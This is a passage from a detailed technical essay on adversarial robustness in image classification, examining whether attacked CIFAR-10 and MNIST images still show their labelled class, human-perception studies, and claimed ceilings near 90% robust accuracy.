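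Tramèr and colleagues show this with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple takes an l2 perturbation of 19, and random noise of the same size is barely visible. A classifier should change its answer for the pineapple but not for the noise, even though the two perturbations are the same size. The same can happen in any dataset with small objects, since covering one takes only a small change.

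The perturbation size needed to change what an image shows also differs from image to image. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that contrast explains part of this. In their CIFAR-10 and SVHN examples, high-contrast images kept their class even under large perturbations, while low-contrast images lost it under smaller ones. For instance, a small change could be enough to hide a grey bird against a grey sky. If they are right, a single perturbation budget for a whole dataset will be too large for some images and smaller than necessary for others.

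A learned distance, LPIPS, was also tested. It compares a neural network's internal responses to two images and agrees fairly well with people's judgements of similarity. LPIPS failed to separate perturbations that had changed an image's class from those that had not when it was computed with an ordinary network, but it separated them well when computed with an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training seems to bring a network's internal features closer to the ones people use, and this also seems to be why attacks on such networks are more likely to change what an image shows.

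### What an attack on a robust network adds

Addepalli and colleagues explain the difference between ordinary and robust networks with a small model borrowed from earlier work. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\alpha y,\,1)$$

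The strong feature x₁ stands for what people use to recognize an image, such as the shape of an animal's head. Each weak feature is almost pure noise, but is slightly correlated with the correct label.

Suppose there are 3,072 weak features and α is 0.054. Averaging the features cancels the noise, and the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time, so the weak features are very useful for classification. But shifting each of them by 0.108 against the label reverses the average, which makes a classifier that relies on it almost always wrong. The same shift takes x₁ from 1 to 0.892 at worst, so a person who goes by x₁ notices nothing wrong.

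A robust classifier can't rely on the weak features, because the attack controls them. It has to use x₁, which matches the label only 90% of the time if p is 0.9. An attack can change this classifier's answer only by pushing x₁ past zero, which also changes the feature that people rely on.

The gradients of real networks show a similar contrast, though these networks don't divide their inputs so neatly. In an ordinary network, the gradient is spread over many faint patterns and looks like static. Adversarial training makes those patterns useless, so the network relies on larger structures such as outlines, textures and patches of colour. An attack that follows this network's gradient adds or removes those structures. Addepalli and colleagues report that, with a large enough perturbation budget, the attacked image tends to look like the class the network now predicts.

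They rely on this effect in their training method. To produce images whose class has changed, they attack the network they are training with a large perturbation budget and use its own prediction as a stand-in for the new oracle label. Producing strongly perturbed images that keep their class was harder, because the usual gradient attack altered the content when run on an adversarially trained network, so they added a penalty based on LPIPS. For testing at 16/255, they used attacks that need no gradients, including Square, because these disrupt a network's prediction but are less likely to make the image show another class.

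Most of the perturbations that AutoAttack saves come from its gradient-based attacks, which on a robust network are the most likely to change what the image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the images that fooled their CIFAR-10 model and described altered edges, textures and colours in the most important parts of the picture. They attribute these changes to the scale of the adversarial training, since the attack itself is simple.

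### Experiments on people

The effect of a perturbation on people depends heavily on which network produced it. Elsayed and colleagues took ten networks with ordinary training, put a layer that imitates the blur of the human retina in front of each, and looked for perturbations that fooled all ten at once. Their 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

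Any noise might cause mistakes in such a brief glimpse, so as a control the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. This kept its strength and texture but broke its fit with the image. On two other networks, the original perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed the answer for fewer than 1.5% of images. People were also less accurate with the originals. For cats and dogs, 22 of 35 participants did worse with the originals than with the flipped perturbations, as did 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage.

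In another condition, neither option was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the perturbation's target class more often than chance. This is good evidence that the perturbations carry some information about the target class, rather than only degrading the image.

However, these perturbations had a size of 32/255 or more, and the time limit caused much of the effect. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs at 32/255. They were wrong on 13.5% of the perturbed images and 8.9% of the flipped controls. So most of these images kept their class at four times the standard budget when people had unlimited time to look.

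Veerabadran and colleagues also tested much smaller perturbations, from 2/255 to 16/255, with nearly 400 people in each experiment and no time limit. In one experiment, each person saw two versions of the same photograph, say an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and chose which looked more like a cat. At 2/255, people chose the version perturbed towards the class in question 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A separate neural network did so 85.3% of the time. The human effect was small but reliable, and it grew with the size of the perturbation.

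A perturbation can influence a forced comparison between two images without changing the oracle label of either. The participants compared two omelettes and never had to believe that either was a cat, so their choices aren't evidence that the images were invalid. When people classified single perturbed images, they made relatively few errors, even at 16/255.

Gaziv and colleagues obtained far larger effects by attacking robust networks. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each image for 200 milliseconds and gave them nine classes to choose from, such as dog, frog and insect. They generated the perturbations using four versions of the same network, of which one had ordinary training and three were adversarially trained at l2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

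When the robust network trained at 3 was used to make perturbations of size 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the attack aimed at a particular class, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect, and neither did blending in a real photograph of the target class within the same limit. On photographs collected from the internet and social media, people chose the attack's target class 55% of the time.

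These figures don't carry over directly to the standard benchmark. In a picture of this size, changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of about 12, and the headline results used a perturbation two and a half times as large. Gaziv and colleagues also found that networks trained against l-infinity attacks, the kind in the main RobustBench tables, were significantly less effective at steering people towards a chosen class than those trained against l2 attacks. People also had to pick one of nine classes, with no "none of these" option, so the 90% figure mixes pictures that convincingly showed something else with pictures in which people could make out nothing and guessed.

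Response options can strongly affect the results of such experiments. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports five experiments that varied the available answers, the choice of images and the attack. Agreement between people and networks fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for these factors, and the earlier agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. This criticism is stronger against weak effects in two-way choices than against a 60% success rate among nine options, but it is still a good reason to let viewers say that they see no class.

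*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) provides more recent evidence, at a limit of exactly 8/255. It studies a defence that combines a network's own predictions at several resolutions. It corrects attacks that had exceeded the limit and reports that successful perturbations within 8/255 "not infrequently" affected people in the same way as the model. Observers overwhelmingly called one altered house a road, and consistently took an altered sea for a mountain. "Not infrequently" doesn't give a rate, and the examples could be the most striking ones, but one clear example is enough to refute the assumption that this never happens. The 727 invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues counted on CIFAR-10 also came from attacks at 8/255, so the problem extends beyond a few isolated examples.

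### Whether better models produce more invalid images

If attacks on robust networks change pictures more, invalid images should become a bigger problem as the networks improve, for two reasons. The attack may create more invalid images, because the network's gradients follow visible features more closely. Invalid images may also make up a larger share of the failures because other failures disappear. Suppose an attack produces 500 invalid images on each of two models. If the weaker model fails on 5,000 test images, 10% of its failures are invalid. If the stronger one fails on 2,500, the share is 20%.

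The limiting case of the second effect is a classifier that always returns the oracle label, so that f(x′) = O(x′) for every image x′. AutoAttack records a failure only if it finds a perturbation with f(x + δ) ≠ y. For this classifier, that means O(x + δ) ≠ y, so the perturbed image is invalid by definition. All of the classifier's failures would be invalid images, and it would still score below 100% if AutoAttack found even one within the budget.

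Real models needn't approach that ideal. A network can also raise its robust accuracy by being insensitive to changes that people would notice, as some MNIST networks are. Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained with larger perturbation budgets matched people's labels less often on the relabelled digits. An attack on such a network may find few successful perturbations, valid or invalid.

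Robust training doesn't guarantee human-like judgement either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and Lapid (2026) compared four highly robust ImageNet classifiers with 60 people who chose between two categories for each image. On the images designed to make pairs of other models disagree, all four classifiers predicted people's choices better than chance, but less accurately than the majority answer of the other participants did. The same was true of 17 more models from RobustBench. When the researchers took account of people's and models' confidence, they found only a weak correspondence, and only for the two convolutional networks. They did not measure how often attacks on these classifiers produce invalid images, but their results make it unsafe to assume that a higher rank means a closer match to human vision.

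Gaziv and colleagues' four networks provide the closest thing to a measured trend, but the effect on people did not rise steadily with training budget. The ordinary network's perturbations barely affected people. The network trained at a budget of 1 was less aligned with people than the one trained at 3, but the one trained at 10 disrupted their answers less than the one trained at 3 for the same size of perturbation. Training budget is also a different measure from leaderboard position. The type of network may matter too. Veerabadran and colleagues found that perturbations from an attention-based network, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, looked more like the target class to people than those from a convolutional network of similar accuracy. The attention-based network's perturbations also contained more edge-like structure.

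Bartoldson and colleagues counted invalid images for only one model, so their result doesn't show how the number changes as models become more robust. There is good evidence that attacks on robust networks produce more invalid images than attacks on ordinary ones, but a further rise among increasingly robust networks is still a prediction. Testing it would mean attacking several models of increasing robust accuracy on the same test images, and having the same viewers label the results without knowing which model each came from.

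## A human study of the images that defeat the best CIFAR-10 model

Bartoldson and colleagues seem to have made the only count of invalid images for a top-ranked CIFAR-10 classifier. Their forecasts showed robust accuracy levelling off near 90% however much computing power went into training, so either the forecasts were wrong or nobody could get a perfect score. To investigate, they took the 2,629 images that their best network, a WideResNet-94-16, misclassified under AutoAttack and asked people what was in them.

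### How the raters labelled the images

Three members of the research team labelled the images, with GPT-4 as a fourth rater. A web page showed each person a perturbed image. The person chose one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and marked their confidence as low or higher, with "low" meaning that the class was very hard to work out. They then labelled the clean version of the same image. They worked in batches of 100 images, at home or in the office, over several days. Each person gave 5,258 labels, for a total of 15,774. They received no special training because they already knew the dataset, and its classes are few and mostly distinct.

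GPT-4 labelled only the perturbed versions. The team prompted it with the ten classes, let it reason freely and asked it to finish with a class and a confidence. In a trial on some of the images, a longer prompt warning that they might have been attacked improved its performance by about 5%. The team dropped the warning because it contained details the human raters had not explicitly received.

Raters had no "none of these" option, so a rater who could make out nothing still had to pick a class and would sometimes pick the original label by luck. The team therefore called an image valid only if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one human chose it with high confidence. They accepted a single confident human because confident humans were usually right, but they didn't count GPT-4's confidence.

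By this rule, 1,902 of the images were valid and 727 were invalid. Leaving out the invalid ones would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The team classed 39% of the invalid images, about 284, as deceptive because the network and a majority of the people gave the same wrong answer. The others count as ambiguous. This split is rough, since two hesitant people who happen to agree with the network are enough for an image to be classed as deceptive. If all three people clearly saw a frog and the network answered "deer", the image would count as ambiguous.

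### Two figures that are easy to confuse

On average, a person gave the original label for 1,675 of the 2,629 perturbed images, or 64%. GPT-4 did so for 1,160, or 44%. To get an accuracy for the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that the raters would have labelled all 7,371 remaining images correctly:

$$\frac{7371+1675}{10000}=90.46\%$$

The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4. Neither number measures robustness to attack, because AutoAttack perturbed the images to fool the WideResNet, not the raters.

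An average human accuracy of 90.46% means an error rate of about 9.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues sometimes describe this as attacks making 10% of the test images invalid, and LLNL, the US national laboratory where they work, repeats the claim in its own article about the research. But the 727 images that the team judged invalid are only 7.3% of the test set. The other errors were on images that the study itself counts as valid. The paper also gives an average human accuracy of 96.46% after removing the invalid images, and the two averages together show how the answers divide:

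| Images | Number | Average person right | Average person wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 1,902 | about 1,574 | about 328 |
| Judged invalid | 727 | about 101 | about 626 |
| All that defeated the network | 2,629 | 1,675 | 954 |

About a third of an average person's mistakes were therefore on valid images. This can happen because an image is valid if just one of the three people confidently gives the correct answer, and the other two may have missed it. So "about 10%" is a rate of human error, while 7.3% is the figure for invalid images.

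### How much of the error the attack caused

People also mislabelled some of the clean versions. Bartoldson and colleagues write that average human performance was "25% lower" on the attacked images than on the clean ones, and that each person's performance fell by at least 21%. They don't say in the text whether these are percentage points or relative changes, so both readings are worth calculating.

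If the drop is in percentage points, people were right on about 89% of the clean versions and missed about 300. If it is relative, they were right on about 85% and missed about 400. They missed 954 of the perturbed versions, so the attack added about 560 to 660 mistakes per person, or 5.6% to 6.6% of the test set. The other 300 to 400 mistakes would probably have happened anyway, because the picture was hard, the rater slipped or the stored label was wrong.

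The order of the images makes this split less certain. The rater always saw the clean version after the perturbed one, which may have made the clean version easier to label correctly. It may also have made it harder if, for example, the rater had just mistaken a horse for a dog and stuck to that answer. An audit could avoid this problem by showing the two versions to different people. The order doesn't affect the count of 727, which uses only the answers to the perturbed versions.

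Bartoldson and colleagues describe all 2,629 images as created by AutoAttack, but the network misclassifies 632 of them without any attack, and a standard AutoAttack run leaves such images unchanged. Unless the team attacked those 632 separately, the raters saw the same picture twice in 24% of the pairs.

In that case the attack did more damage to the images it changed. Its 560 to 660 extra mistakes per person would all fall on the other 1,997 images, lowering accuracy on those by 28 to 33 points. Some of the 727 invalid images would also never have been perturbed. They may have been unclear or mislabeled from the start. A wrong label would look like deception in this study, because the people and the network would agree on a class that the dataset counts as incorrect.

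There is good reason to expect such images among the 632. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labelled each clean CIFAR-10 test image. They gave every image an uncertainty score:

$$u(x)=1-\eta_y(x)+\max_{c\neq y}\eta_c(x)$$

Here η_c(x) is the share of people who chose class c, and y is the stored label. The score is 0 if everyone chooses y, 0.7 if 60% choose y and 30% choose one other class, and 2 if everyone chooses the same wrong class. It averages below 0.1 over the whole test set, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the clean images that leading robust networks misclassified. The networks' mistakes on clean images therefore tend to fall on pictures that people also disagree about.

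The published averages limit how many of the 727 invalid images the attack could have left unchanged. An image is invalid only if at least two of the three people missed it. Given how often people missed the clean versions, at most about 450 images could have had two such misses if the drop is in percentage points, or about 600 if it is relative. If raters always gave the same answer to the same picture, the attack must have altered at least about 280 of the invalid images in the first case, or 130 in the second. The true number is probably far higher because the attack added so many mistakes, but finding it would require the individual answers.

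### How far the count depends on the rule

The validity rule is generous to images that look like two things at once. Suppose an image could equally well be a cat or a dog, and each of the four raters guesses between them with low confidence. The probability that at least two choose the original label is

$$1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^4-4\left(\tfrac12\right)^4=\tfrac{11}{16}\approx 69\%$$

So if a hundred images were split this way, the rule would call only about 31 of them invalid. Raters guessing among three classes would pass an image 41% of the time, and raters guessing among all ten would pass it only 5% of the time. The rule therefore works well for a blur in which nobody can see anything but badly for a convincing cross between two animals.

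This gets worse when the people viewing the cat-dog are all sure of their answers, because a single vote for the original label is then enough, and the image passes 87.5% of the time. If two people are certain a picture shows a dog and one is certain it shows a cat, there is little reason to give it a definite label.

The rule seems less likely to reject good images than to pass bad ones. If each rater has a 70% chance of labelling an image correctly, always with low confidence, the image has an 8% chance of getting fewer than two correct answers and being called invalid. Adding GPT-4 as a rater made the rule more lenient, because its vote could change an image's verdict from invalid to valid but never the reverse.

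The averages don't show exactly how much the count would change under another rule, but they do set limits. The three people made about 985 mistakes in total on valid images, with at most two on any one image. They also gave about 300 correct answers on invalid images, each on a different image, because an invalid image can have at most one correct answer.

| Requirement for a valid image | Invalid images |
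|---|---|
| At least one of the four raters is right | At most about 420 |
| Two of the four raters are right, or one confident human (the rule used) | 727 |
| At least two of the three people are right | 727 to about 1,220 |
| All three people are right | About 1,220 to 1,710 |

If all three people had to agree, as a 70% threshold would require, 12% to 17% of the test set would be invalid, roughly double the published share. The strictest rule isn't necessarily the best, because some of the extra images would be readable pictures that one person labelled carelessly. But the published count of 727 comes from one reasonable choice among several, and most of the stricter choices give a larger number.

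### The raters, and the images they never saw

The study had only three raters, all from the team whose network was being tested, and they knew that every image had defeated it. This might have led them to distrust the obvious answer and call a plain dog a cat, or they might have become unusually good at seeing through the perturbations. The web page also displayed a running score of how often each rater had been right and how often they had agreed with the network, which gave them a lot of feedback to learn from over 2,629 images. None of this shows that the count is badly wrong, but we can't tell how different it would be with thirty raters from outside the team.

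The 90.46% figure also assumes that people would label the other 7,371 images correctly. Nobody checked this, so Bartoldson and colleagues call the figure an upper bound on average human performance. Every 1% of those images that people mislabeled would lower it by 0.74 points. AutoAttack's output contains these images in their clean form, so most should be easy. Zhang and Evans's data support that, at least for an older network with 59.5% robust accuracy. When they removed the 2% of test images with the highest uncertainty scores, its robust accuracy rose to 60.4%. This implies that the network had failed on around 170 of those 200 images under attack and classified about 30 correctly. Those 30 are among the most disputed images in the test set, and people would certainly mislabel a few of them.

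The 7,371 images might also include invariance adversarial examples, where the animal changes but the network's answer doesn't. AutoAttack doesn't save those, so the 727 covers only invalid images that counted against the network.

Independent raters could settle some of these doubts, but nobody appears to have repeated the study. The team put a small part of the data online as the *Human Perception Robustness Quiz*, in which anyone can label 25 perturbed images and then their clean versions. The quiz is a weak replication because people choose whether to take it, they read in the introduction that these perturbations trick humans, and 25 images are too few to establish a rate. The quiz instructions also include a rule that moose count as deer, which is missing from the instructions on the original raters' page. Any moose in the study could therefore have caused a human error unrelated to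 the attack.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits* (Bartoldson, 2024) comes with public code for training the networks and deriving the forecasts. More data from the human study is available on request. In April 2026, RobustBench still counted all 2,629 images as failures.

### The forecast of a ceiling near 90%

The forecasts that prompted the study are scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs to predict how performance changes with scale. Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million adjustable weights, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generators of varying quality. The team measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and would be 0 for a perfect match. For images of perfect quality, their main formula is

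$$L(N,D)=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48$$

L is the loss on attacked test images, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last term is constant, so 0.48 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images.

A loss isn't an accuracy, so the team fitted a straight line to the networks they had already trained:

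$$\text{accuracy}=1.2575-0.7496\times L$$

With L = 0.48 this gives 89.8%, the source of the claim that robust accuracy will level off near 90%.

Close to the existing data, the formula does well. For the team's best network, with 366 million weights, 500 million training images and an FID of about 1.65, the version with quality terms gives a loss of about 0.70 and an accuracy of about 74%. AutoAttack measured 73.71%. The ceiling, however, is a long way from any network that exists, and it moves when the assumptions change. The team also fitted the main formula with some previously excluded runs added back, and tried a second formula that treats data quality differently. Putting all their loss floors through the same line gives:

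| Formula | Training images | Remaining loss | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Perfect quality | 0.48 | 89.8% |
| Main, excluded runs added back | Perfect quality | 0.49 | 89.0% |
| Second | Perfect quality | 0.52 | 86.8% |
| Second | From an existing good generator | 0.55 | 84.5% |
| Main | From an existing good generator | 0.56 | 83.8% |

The 90% ceiling therefore requires unlimited synthetic images that match the real ones perfectly. It drops to about 84% with a generator the team actually used.

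The straight line is the weakest part of the argument. It fits the observed networks very closely (R² = 0.98), but an accuracy of about 74% corresponds to a loss of about 0.69, so using the line at 0.48 extends it well past the data. The line predicts 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34 and an impossible 126% at zero loss, so the true relationship must bend somewhere. Nobody knows whether it bends before the loss falls to 0.48.

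A remaining loss also doesn't have to mean remaining mistakes. A classifier that gave the right class a probability of 62% on every image would never make an error, but its cross-entropy loss would be 0.48. The loss in these forecasts is more complicated, because it combines performance on clean images with a penalty for changing the prediction under attack. Still, adversarial training encourages networks to be unsure, so some of the 0.48 may come from predictions that are correct.

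In practice, current methods are far from reaching the ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance with these methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best network. That many operations would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

### Whether the two 90% figures confirm each other

The forecast is 89.8%, and the human study's figure is 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues see the closeness as support for both, and LLNL's article says that the human study corroborates the forecast. The closeness does give some support, because the scaling laws used no human answers and the labelling used no training runs. If some attacked images no longer show their labelled class, we would also expect the scaling laws to have a limit below 100%.

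But the two numbers measure different things. The forecast is for enormous future networks, each facing an attack designed against it, while the human figure is for images designed against one existing network. The human figure also includes 7,371 images that the raters never saw. Running AutoAttack against a much better network would produce different perturbations and possibly a different number of invalid images.

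How closely the forecasts match human accuracy also depends on which figures one compares. The forecasts use a simpler attack that leaves accuracy about one point higher than AutoAttack does, so the comparable ceiling is nearer 89%. The human figure of 90.46% includes mistakes that people would have made on the clean images. A ceiling based only on the 727 invalid images would be 92.7%, and one based only on the mistakes added by the attack would be 93.4% to 94.4%. The forecasts range from about 84% to 90%. The highest forecast and the lowest human figure match to within a point, but most other pairs don't.

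Wrong labels in the test set could also account for part of the agreement, because they lower both a perfect classifier's score in the forecast and the human raters' score in the study, even without an attack.

The match is decent evidence that the ceiling is below 100%, which the existence of invalid images already suggested, but it is poor evidence that the ceiling is 90%. The numerical agreement looks mostly like coincidence.

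### Other estimates of a ceiling

Researchers have tried to calculate a limit on robust accuracy in other ways, and their answers are far apart. Zhang and Evans start from the mistakes that a classifier makes on clean images. If it misclassifies some picture, then every picture within the perturbation budget of that one is vulnerable too, because an attack can move it there. A classifier with a given amount of clean error does best if its mistakes lie close together, where they endanger the fewest neighbours. The ceiling is therefore

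$$1-\min_{E}\big\{\mu(E_\varepsilon)\;:\;\mu(E)\ge\alpha,\;\bar u(E)\ge\gamma\big\}$$

E is the set of misclassified images, μ(E) is its share of all images, and E_ε is E enlarged to include every image within the perturbation budget. The condition μ(E) ≥ α sets the minimum clean error. Earlier work used only this condition, so the mistakes could fall on any images, even the clearest photographs. Zhang and Evans also required the mistakes to have an average uncertainty score of at least γ, as the mistakes of real networks do.

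At 8/255, with at least 8% clean error and γ = 0.17, their ceiling on robust accuracy is about 82%. Without the condition on uncertainty it is about 90%, which matches estimates from unrelated methods. The best network at the time had 66% robust accuracy.

Neither figure tests the ceiling in the human study. The network that Bartoldson and colleagues attacked has a clean error of 6.3%, below the 8% that the estimate assumes, so its ceiling should be higher. Zhang and Evans also count a mistake only when the classifier's answer differs from the true label of the perturbed picture. If a perturbation turns a horse into a dog and the classifier answers "dog", they count the answer as correct, whereas AutoAttack counts it as a failure. Their ceiling would exist even if no perturbation produced an invalid image. It may also be too low, because it comes from a step-by-step search over 5,000 images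 for the best place to put the mistakes, and a better search could find a more compact set.

Zhang and Sun (2024) give a much lower estimate in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier could achieve on a task, given that some inputs could belong to more than one class, such as a photograph that looks like a cat but might be the back of a dog. They argue that requiring robustness raises this error, because every input within the budget of an image must then receive that image's label. Where the neighbourhoods of a cat and a dog overlap, no classifier can satisfy both requirements. They calculate that no classifier could exceed 67.49% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255. The best certified (formally proven) result they cite is 62.84%.

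However, a network that scores 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255 already seems to exceed this limit, at four times the budget. A classifier that keeps the right answer within 8/255 also keeps it within 2/255, so its score at 2/255 must be at least as high. This is not a strict contradiction, because AutoAttack can overstate robustness. But for the limit to hold, AutoAttack would have to have missed successful perturbations on more than 600 images.

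The limit is more likely to be too low. Zhang and Sun estimated how densely each class fills the space of possible images by spreading every known image into a smooth bump and adding the bumps together. With 3,072 dimensions and only thousands of images, the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on how wide the bumps are. Yang and colleagues found no test image of one class within 56 steps of a training image of another, which suggests that the classes overlap less than Zhang and Sun estimated.

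The argument's treatment of human disagreement is another reason to doubt it. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), which extends the argument to classifiers that may fail on a small share of perturbations, cites CIFAR-10H as showing that people give uncertain labels to over a third of CIFAR-10 images. Under one of Zhang and Sun's theorems, no classifier can be robust on an image whose label is at all uncertain. Together, these claims would cap robust accuracy below 67% even for the tiniest perturbation. Yet Zhang and Evans found that more than 80% of the same images have uncertainty scores below 0.1, so the disagreement usually amounts to one or two votes. A benchmark stores a single label for each image, and a classifier can match it under every perturbation even if one person in fifty would have chosen another class.

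## How invalid images move the reported accuracy and the ranking

An invalid image can raise or lower the reported accuracy, depending on whether the classifier still assigns it the stored label.

### The size and direction of the error

Suppose that a share q of the scored images is invalid. The classifier gives the stored label on a share a of the valid images and on a share r of the invalid ones. The benchmark counts them all together and reports

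$$R=(1-q)\,a+q\,r$$

Subtracting a gives the error:

$$R-a=q\,(r-a)$$

When an image no longer shows its labeled class, a classifier that sees it as people do rarely gives the stored label. Its r, the fraction of invalid images on which it gives the stored label, is therefore close to 0, and its reported accuracy is too low. A classifier that ignores a real change of class has an r close to 1, and its reported accuracy is too high. For example, if 10% of the images are invalid and accuracy on the valid ones is 80%, the reported accuracy is 72% when r = 0, which is eight points too low, and 82% when r = 1, which is two points too high.

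Those two points understate the trouble with a classifier that ignores changes of class, because a leaves out the invalid images altogether. Let h be the share of invalid images on which the classifier gives the oracle label. Its agreement with people over all the images is then

$$H=(1-q)\,a+q\,h\qquad\text{so}\qquad R-H=q\,(r-h)$$

No answer can match both the stored label and a different oracle label, so h is at most 1 − r. In the example, r = 1, so h = 0, and the classifier agrees with people on 72% of the images while its reported accuracy is 82%.

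### Recalculating the CIFAR-10 score

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images only among their network's failures, so r is 0 for all 727 of them. The reported score and the score without them are

$$\frac{7371}{10000}=73.71\%\qquad\qquad\frac{7371}{10000-727}=\frac{7371}{9273}=79.49\%$$

The formula gives the same difference: 0.0727 × (0 − 0.7949) is −0.0578, or 5.78 points. The failure rate drops from 26.3% to 20.5%.

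Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images to better estimate how close the network is to human performance, but the correction barely changes the gap. They put average human accuracy at 90.46% with the invalid images and 96.46% without them, so the network trails by 16.75 points before the correction and 16.97 points after it. The network's accuracy rises from 81.5% to 82.4% of the human score. People also missed most of the invalid images, so removing them raises both scores by about six points.

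The corrected score also depends on how strict the validity rule is. The published averages from the human study limit how many images other rules would have rejected, and each count implies a different accuracy:

| Requirement for a valid image | Invalid images | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the four raters is right | At most about 420 | At most about 76.9% |
| Two of the four raters are right, or one confident human (the rule used) | 727 | 79.5% |
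| At least two of the three people are right | 727 to about 1,220 | 79.5% to 84.0% |
| All three people are right | About 1,220 to 1,710 | 84.0% to 88.9% |

The score rises with every row because the raters saw only images that the network got wrong. A stricter rule throws out more of these images and none that the network got right, so this kind of audit cannot lower the score.

### What removing the images leaves open

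Robust accuracy depends on every perturbation within the budget, but the raters saw only one attacked version of each image, the first that AutoAttack found. Suppose the saved perturbation turned a horse into something people call a dog. Another perturbation within the budget might leave an obvious horse that the network still calls a dog, which would be a genuine error.

Let T be the share of test images on which the network keeps the stored label under every valid perturbation. If all 727 images also have a valid perturbation that defeats the network, T is 73.71%. If none of them do, the network deserves credit for all 727:

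$$\frac{7371+727}{10000}=80.98\%$$

Some of the 727 images may have no valid version, for example because the stored label was wrong from the start. Dropping only those images from the test gives a result within the same range.

The 79.49% figure is near the top of the range. Removing the 727 images gives the same score as keeping them and assuming that the network would withstand every valid perturbation on about 578 of them. That assumption seems generous, because a much smaller change than the one AutoAttack saved may have been enough to change the network's answer while the image still showed a horse.

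Minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake, could narrow the range. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) combines several of them to estimate this smallest perturbation for each image. If a perturbation of 3/255 makes the network misclassify the horse, people will very probably still see a horse, and the failure is fair. The test can't prove that a failure is unfair, because even if the smallest successful perturbation changes what people see, another one within the budget may not. Nobody appears to have run such attacks on the 727 images.

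The lower limit of 73.71% holds only if AutoAttack found a successful perturbation for every image that has one. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls AutoAttack's figure an upper bound on true robust accuracy. That is correct if robust accuracy means the share of images that keep the stored label under every perturbation. But T excludes invalid perturbations, so it can be higher than AutoAttack's figure.

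Nobody has checked the network's 7,371 successes for invalid images. Some of these images may have had wrong or doubtful labels before any attack. If 1% did, also removing those 74 would lower the corrected accuracy from 79.49% to 79.32%, so the effect is small unless such images are common.

Some perturbations of the successes may also change what people see without changing the network's answer. These don't affect T, which covers only valid perturbations, but they matter if the classifier should match people's answers on every perturbed image they can label. By that standard, the network's score could be well below 73.71%, and the CIFAR-10 study gives no lower bound for it.

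### A certified classifier that ignores changes of class

Handwritten digits provide the clearest case of a score that is too high. Tramèr and colleagues took an MNIST classifier whose answer provably matches the test label on 87% of the test digits under any perturbation up to ε = 0.4. They tested it on digits they had altered within that limit to make people see a different number.

Their introduction reports that the classifier agreed with people on 60% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of those altered by hand. These percentages cover every altered digit, including those that people still read as the original number, so they are not results for only the digits whose class changed. The detailed results give 63% instead of 60% for the automatically altered digits.

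| Digits altered at ε = 0.4 | Number | People agreed on a new label | Classifier gave the test label | Classifier agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 100 | 37% | 96% | 63% |
| By hand | 50 | 88% | Not stated | 12% |

The classifier did far worse than 63% on the digits that people relabelled. It disagreed with the test label on only four of the 100 digits altered automatically, so it can have agreed with people on at most four of the 37 they relabelled, or 11%. People relabelled 44 of the 50 digits altered by hand, and the classifier disagreed with people on 44 of the 50, the same result as a classifier that never changed its answer.

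The classifier got 96% of the automated digits right when scored against the test labels, but only 63% when scored against people's labels, so R exceeds H by 33 points. Its accuracy on the digits that people did not relabel was at least 59 out of 63, or 94%, so an auditor who discarded the relabelled digits and scored the rest would find almost nothing wrong with it.

Tramèr and colleagues say that the proof is mathematically correct but doesn't deliver 87% robust accuracy. Whether that criticism is fair depends on the standard for robust accuracy. The guarantee covers every perturbation up to 0.4, including all the valid ones, so 87% is a sound lower limit on T. But it doesn't measure whether the model agrees with people when a perturbation changes the digit.

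The hand-altered digits give a rough estimate of the classifier's accuracy by that second standard. If they are typical, about 88% of test digits have a perturbation within the limit that changes their class. The guarantee covers 87% of test digits, so at least 87 + 88 − 100 = 75% are in both groups, and on each of those the classifier provably keeps its old answer after the class has changed. It can therefore agree with people under every allowed perturbation on at most 25% of test digits. The estimate comes from only 50 digits, but the gap between 25% and 87% is much larger than sampling error could explain.

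A classifier can behave like this and still do well on ordinary test images if it relies on something that usually accompanies the class in the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues give a small model of this, with a true class z of +1 or −1. The main features are

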